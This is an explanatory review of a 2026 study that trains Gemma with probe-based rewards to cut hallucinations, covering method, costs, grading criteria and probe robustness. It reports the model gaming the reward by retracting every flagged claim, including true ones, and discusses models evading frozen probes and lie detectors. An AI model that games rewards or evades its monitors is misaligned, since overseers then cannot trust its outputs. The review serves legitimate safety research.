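They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion weights, and proceeded as follows.

1. **Labelling.** Gemma answered about 21,000 LongFact++ questions four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, extracted about 5 million claims from the answers and checked them by web search. It labelled 65% "supported", 23% "not supported" and 12% "insufficient information".
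2. **Detection.** One probe learned to find where each claim starts and ends, and another to predict whether Gemini would label it "not supported".
3. **Intervention.** When the detection score reaches 0.7, a separate prompt asks the model to maintain, retract or correct the claim in a short continuation of its text.
4. **Scoring.** Two more probes, one for corrections and one for retractions, predict how Gemini would grade the continuation. They read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text.
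5. **Updating.** The model writes 32 continuations for each flagged claim, and training makes those with above-average rewards more probable.

A correction's reward is the probability, according to the probe, that it fixes the error. Retracting is easier, since the model only has to withdraw the claim, so Prasad and colleagues pay less for it:

reward for a retraction = 0.65 × (probe's score − λ)

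After each step, λ changes by 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4), so it rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the continuations. With λ at 0.1, a retraction that scores 0.9 receives a reward of 0.52, while a correction with the same score receives 0.9. Continuations that the original Gemma flags as illegible also lose 0.2, and those it flags as vague receive no reward.

The paper's full results show how the model responded to these incentives. The figures below are for single continuations, as graded by Gemini.

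| Training step | Errors fixed | Errors correctly retracted | Wrongly flagged claims left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 37% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 5% |
| 96 | 10% | 21% | 0.3% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 0% |

The model quickly learned to retract, which was the easy way to earn a reward. Retractions then fell and corrections rose, as λ was meant to ensure. By the end, the model handled 52% of the errors properly, up from 17%.

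The last column shows that the model learned to abandon every claim the detection probe flagged, including true claims flagged by mistake. This unwanted behavior arose because maintaining a claim never earned a reward, even when the claim was true.

### What the 58% consists of

Prasad and colleagues report that their method reduces hallucinations by 58%. The averages behind that figure show where the reduction comes from.

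| | Hallucinations per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original 17.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, without interventions | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, with interventions placed in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting what the interventions resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

Running the trained model without the probes would give only the first 10 points. The model made this gain even though training rewarded only the continuations. Practice at correcting flagged claims seems to have made it a little more careful when first writing claims.

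The 35 points arise because the model's corrections affect what it writes next. After writing "actually, let me check that", the model makes fewer false claims later in the answer, perhaps because it has become more cautious or because it no longer builds on the first error. Much of this effect occurs without reinforcement learning. When Prasad and colleagues gave the original Gemma the same detection probes and put its own interventions in the text, the total reduction was 31%. Supervised fine-tuning on the data behind the reward probes raised it to 39%, in a single run. Reinforcement learning raised it to about 57%, and using the reward probes to choose among 32 continuations for each flagged claim added about one more point.

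The last 13 points are a net figure. Per answer, the interventions resolved 3.1 hallucinations but also withdrew or altered 0.9 claims that the probe had wrongly flagged. Prasad and colleagues count these changes as new errors.

This part of the total also counts a false claim as gone if the model withdraws it in the next sentence. That is reasonable for someone who reads the correction, but the false claim is still in the text. If we count every hallucination the model writes, including those it later corrects, the reduction is 45%.

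### Following 100 hallucinations

Suppose the trained model, with its interventions in the text, produces 100 hallucinations. The detection probe catches 56 of them. The paper's figures for what happens next (22% fixed, 36% retracted and 42% mishandled) are shares of those 56, so the outcome is:

- 12 fixed
- 20 correctly retracted
- 24 caught but mishandled
- 44 never caught

About 32 of every 100 hallucinations are therefore resolved, and the other 68 remain. For every 100 hallucinations, the probe also flags about nine claims that are not hallucinations, and the model drops nearly all of them.

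Prasad and colleagues print a random selection of interventions. In one, the model had cited a 1984 book called *Machine learning* by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. It then correctly wrote that no such book was known and that Valiant had presented this work in research papers. In another, it had written that the European Commission blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom in 2005. The merger was actually blocked in 2019. The model then wrote that it was not aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005 and advised the reader to check, which Gemini classified as a retraction.

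The mishandled cases can leave a reader worse off. After inventing a memoir by the comedian Marc Maron, the model tried to correct itself by saying that he had never published a book, although he has published several. It also cited a real paper on the Soft Actor-Critic algorithm with the wrong conference and authors, then said it did not recognise any algorithm of that name.

### What the rewards cost

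Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini as the grader for the first 300 training steps would have cost $344,064. Each step needs 32,768 rewards, and a web search costs 3.5 cents. Their own rewards took 128 processors 12.43 hours at $2.40 an hour each, or $3,818, which is about 90 times less. (Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web article on the experiment, puts the training run at about $2,500, which is hard to reconcile with the paper.)

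The estimate for Gemini is low, since it covers only the search fees. But the $3,818 leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Gemini checked nearly 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 continuations. At 3.5 cents per request, this labeling cost roughly $58,000. Including this cost, the saving for a single training run is closer to a factor of five or six than 90, although a developer could reuse the probes.

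### Whether the hidden states were needed

Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma write 256 continuations for each flagged claim, then selected the best one using either the reward probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. Selection with the probes fixed or correctly retracted 34% of the errors, compared with 22% for selection by Gemma's ratings and 17% for a single continuation. In an earlier version of the project, they had used Gemma's written ratings as the training reward, and the model came to hallucinate more.

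They conclude that Gemma's hidden states rank the continuations well even though Gemma cannot express that ranking in words. But the comparison favours the probes, which were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, while Gemma was given only a prompt. A fairer test would train Gemma's written verdicts on the same grades. Villuri and colleagues found that much of the knowledge that seemed hidden in models only seemed so because of a badly placed cut-off.

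The probes may also have learned part of the task themselves. *Grounding Probes* (2026) notes that a linear probe recovers only what the hidden states already encode, whereas a probe with several layers can compute the answer itself. The reward probes fall between these extremes because they are small but learn which tokens to attend to and how to combine them. This matters little for training if the scores are good, but it matters more for the tractability argument, since the truth signal would then come partly from Gemini's labels and not from Gemma's pretraining. *Right Makes Might* (2026) gives some support to the original reading, citing work by Guo and colleagues in which a plain linear probe predicted rewards nearly as well as a full reward model.

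### Checks for side effects

Without interventions, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer and the original made 63.6, so the trained model had not improved by saying less. With interventions in the text, it made 59.1 claims, 7% fewer, while the share of claims that were hallucinated fell from 28% to 16%.

The trained model scored within a point of the original on nine of ten standard benchmarks. On the tenth, MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. These tests might miss some damage, since the original Gemma scored only 23% on a set of mathematics problems where Google reports 84%. Gemini compared 999 pairs of answers without being told which model had written each one, and chose the trained model's answer in 508.

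The clearest harm came from mistaken interventions, which derailed the text in about 3% of answers. When a user asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model at one point retracted its claim that the case existed, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had said.

### Gemini's standard of truth

This method requires a criterion for judging claims, though not a definition of truth, and the instructions to Gemini supply one. A claim counts as supported if it refers to a real-world fact and the answer uses it correctly in context, and as unsupported if sources contradict it or it appears fabricated. The instructions give the example of "Clifford is a small, red dog", where "red" is supported but the whole phrase is not. Clifford is an enormous dog in a series of children's books, so Gemini is evidently meant to judge claims about fiction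 by the story.

The choice of labels affects the result more. The label "Insufficient information" covers claims that Gemini could not verify and claims on which its two checks disagreed. Obeso and colleagues counted these as hallucinations, but Prasad and colleagues do not, so a model could improve its score by replacing claims that a search would refute with claims that no search can settle.

Gemini's grades also depend on how accurate a correction must be. In one case, Gemma had invented a perfumer at the Brazilian company Natura. Its correction said that there was no such person and that Natura relies on teams and partners "rather than a single, identifiable 'nose'". Gemini's search found that Natura does have a prominent in-house perfumer, Verônica Kato, but Gemini called the wording acceptable and graded the error as fixed. A stricter grader might have counted the claim about teams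 and partners as a new error.

Prasad and colleagues judged the outcome with the same prompts and tools they had used to label the training data. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of falsehood, the probes will learn to accept it, training may encourage it, and the evaluation will count it as true. In the grader formula, *f* could rise unnoticed. The trained model's own improvement is only 1.8 fewer hallucinations per answer, and Gemini would report the same improvement if it had begun to miss one in ten of the claims it used to flag.

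The evaluation isn't circular, though, because Gemini looks things up and the probes do not. It can therefore catch continuations that exploit a weakness peculiar to the probes. This makes the large rise in properly handled errors good evidence that the model learned more than how to score well on the probes. However, the evaluation cannot reveal Gemini's own mistakes.

In response to this concern, Prasad and colleagues report that they checked more than 500 random examples by hand, using their own web searches. But they don't say how often they agreed with Gemini, so readers can't tell how much its errors might have affected the result. Obeso and colleagues do give figures for their similar procedure with Claude. A person agreed with 84% of 50 labels, and when the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

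In an independent test, specialists would check random claims from the original and trained models without knowing which model made each one. They should concentrate on claims that Gemini had accepted and count unverifiable claims separately. The questions should come from outside LongFact++ and should not end with a request for as many specific details as possible, as the questions in this study did. It would also help to compare the method with training directly on Gemini's labels, as Tian and colleagues did with Wikipedia. No independent replication appears to have been published since the paper came out in February 2026.

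### Why a frozen probe may hold up

If a probe reads the hidden states of the model in training, that model can raise its reward in two ways. It can write better text, or it can change its hidden states so that the same text scores higher. Reading a frozen copy removes the second possibility, because

reward = probe(hidden states of the frozen model as it reads the text)

and the model in training affects this only through the text. Goodfire adds that changing behaviour turned out to be far easier for the model than changing its representations.

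As with any fixed grader, the model could still learn to produce text that misleads the frozen reader. Prasad and colleagues limit this risk by screening the continuations and penalising the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training with lie detectors can produce either honest or evasive models, depending on the conditions.

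After training, the reward probes worked as well on the trained model's hidden states as on the original's. When the probes were used to choose among 32 continuations, the model properly handled 55% of the errors with either set of hidden states. A developer can therefore use the probes without keeping the original model running.

Other experiments suggest this won't always be so, even when nobody trains against the probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a case in which a probe fell below chance after reinforcement learning that had not used it as a reward. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a frozen probe distinguished problems with a derivable answer from problems without one. After reinforcement learning that went wrong, it still separated the two groups well, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99 in one group of runs. But the average score of the underivable problems had risen above zero, the probe's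 original cut-off for classifying a problem as derivable. A developer who uses a fixed threshold, such as the 0.7 for flagging claims, should check it again after training, even if the probe still ranks well.

In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, it was easier for the model to learn the intended behaviour than to evade the probe, but they think it plausible that further optimisation could change this and make their safeguard fail. Their run ended after 360 steps, when the share of errors the model fixed was still rising.
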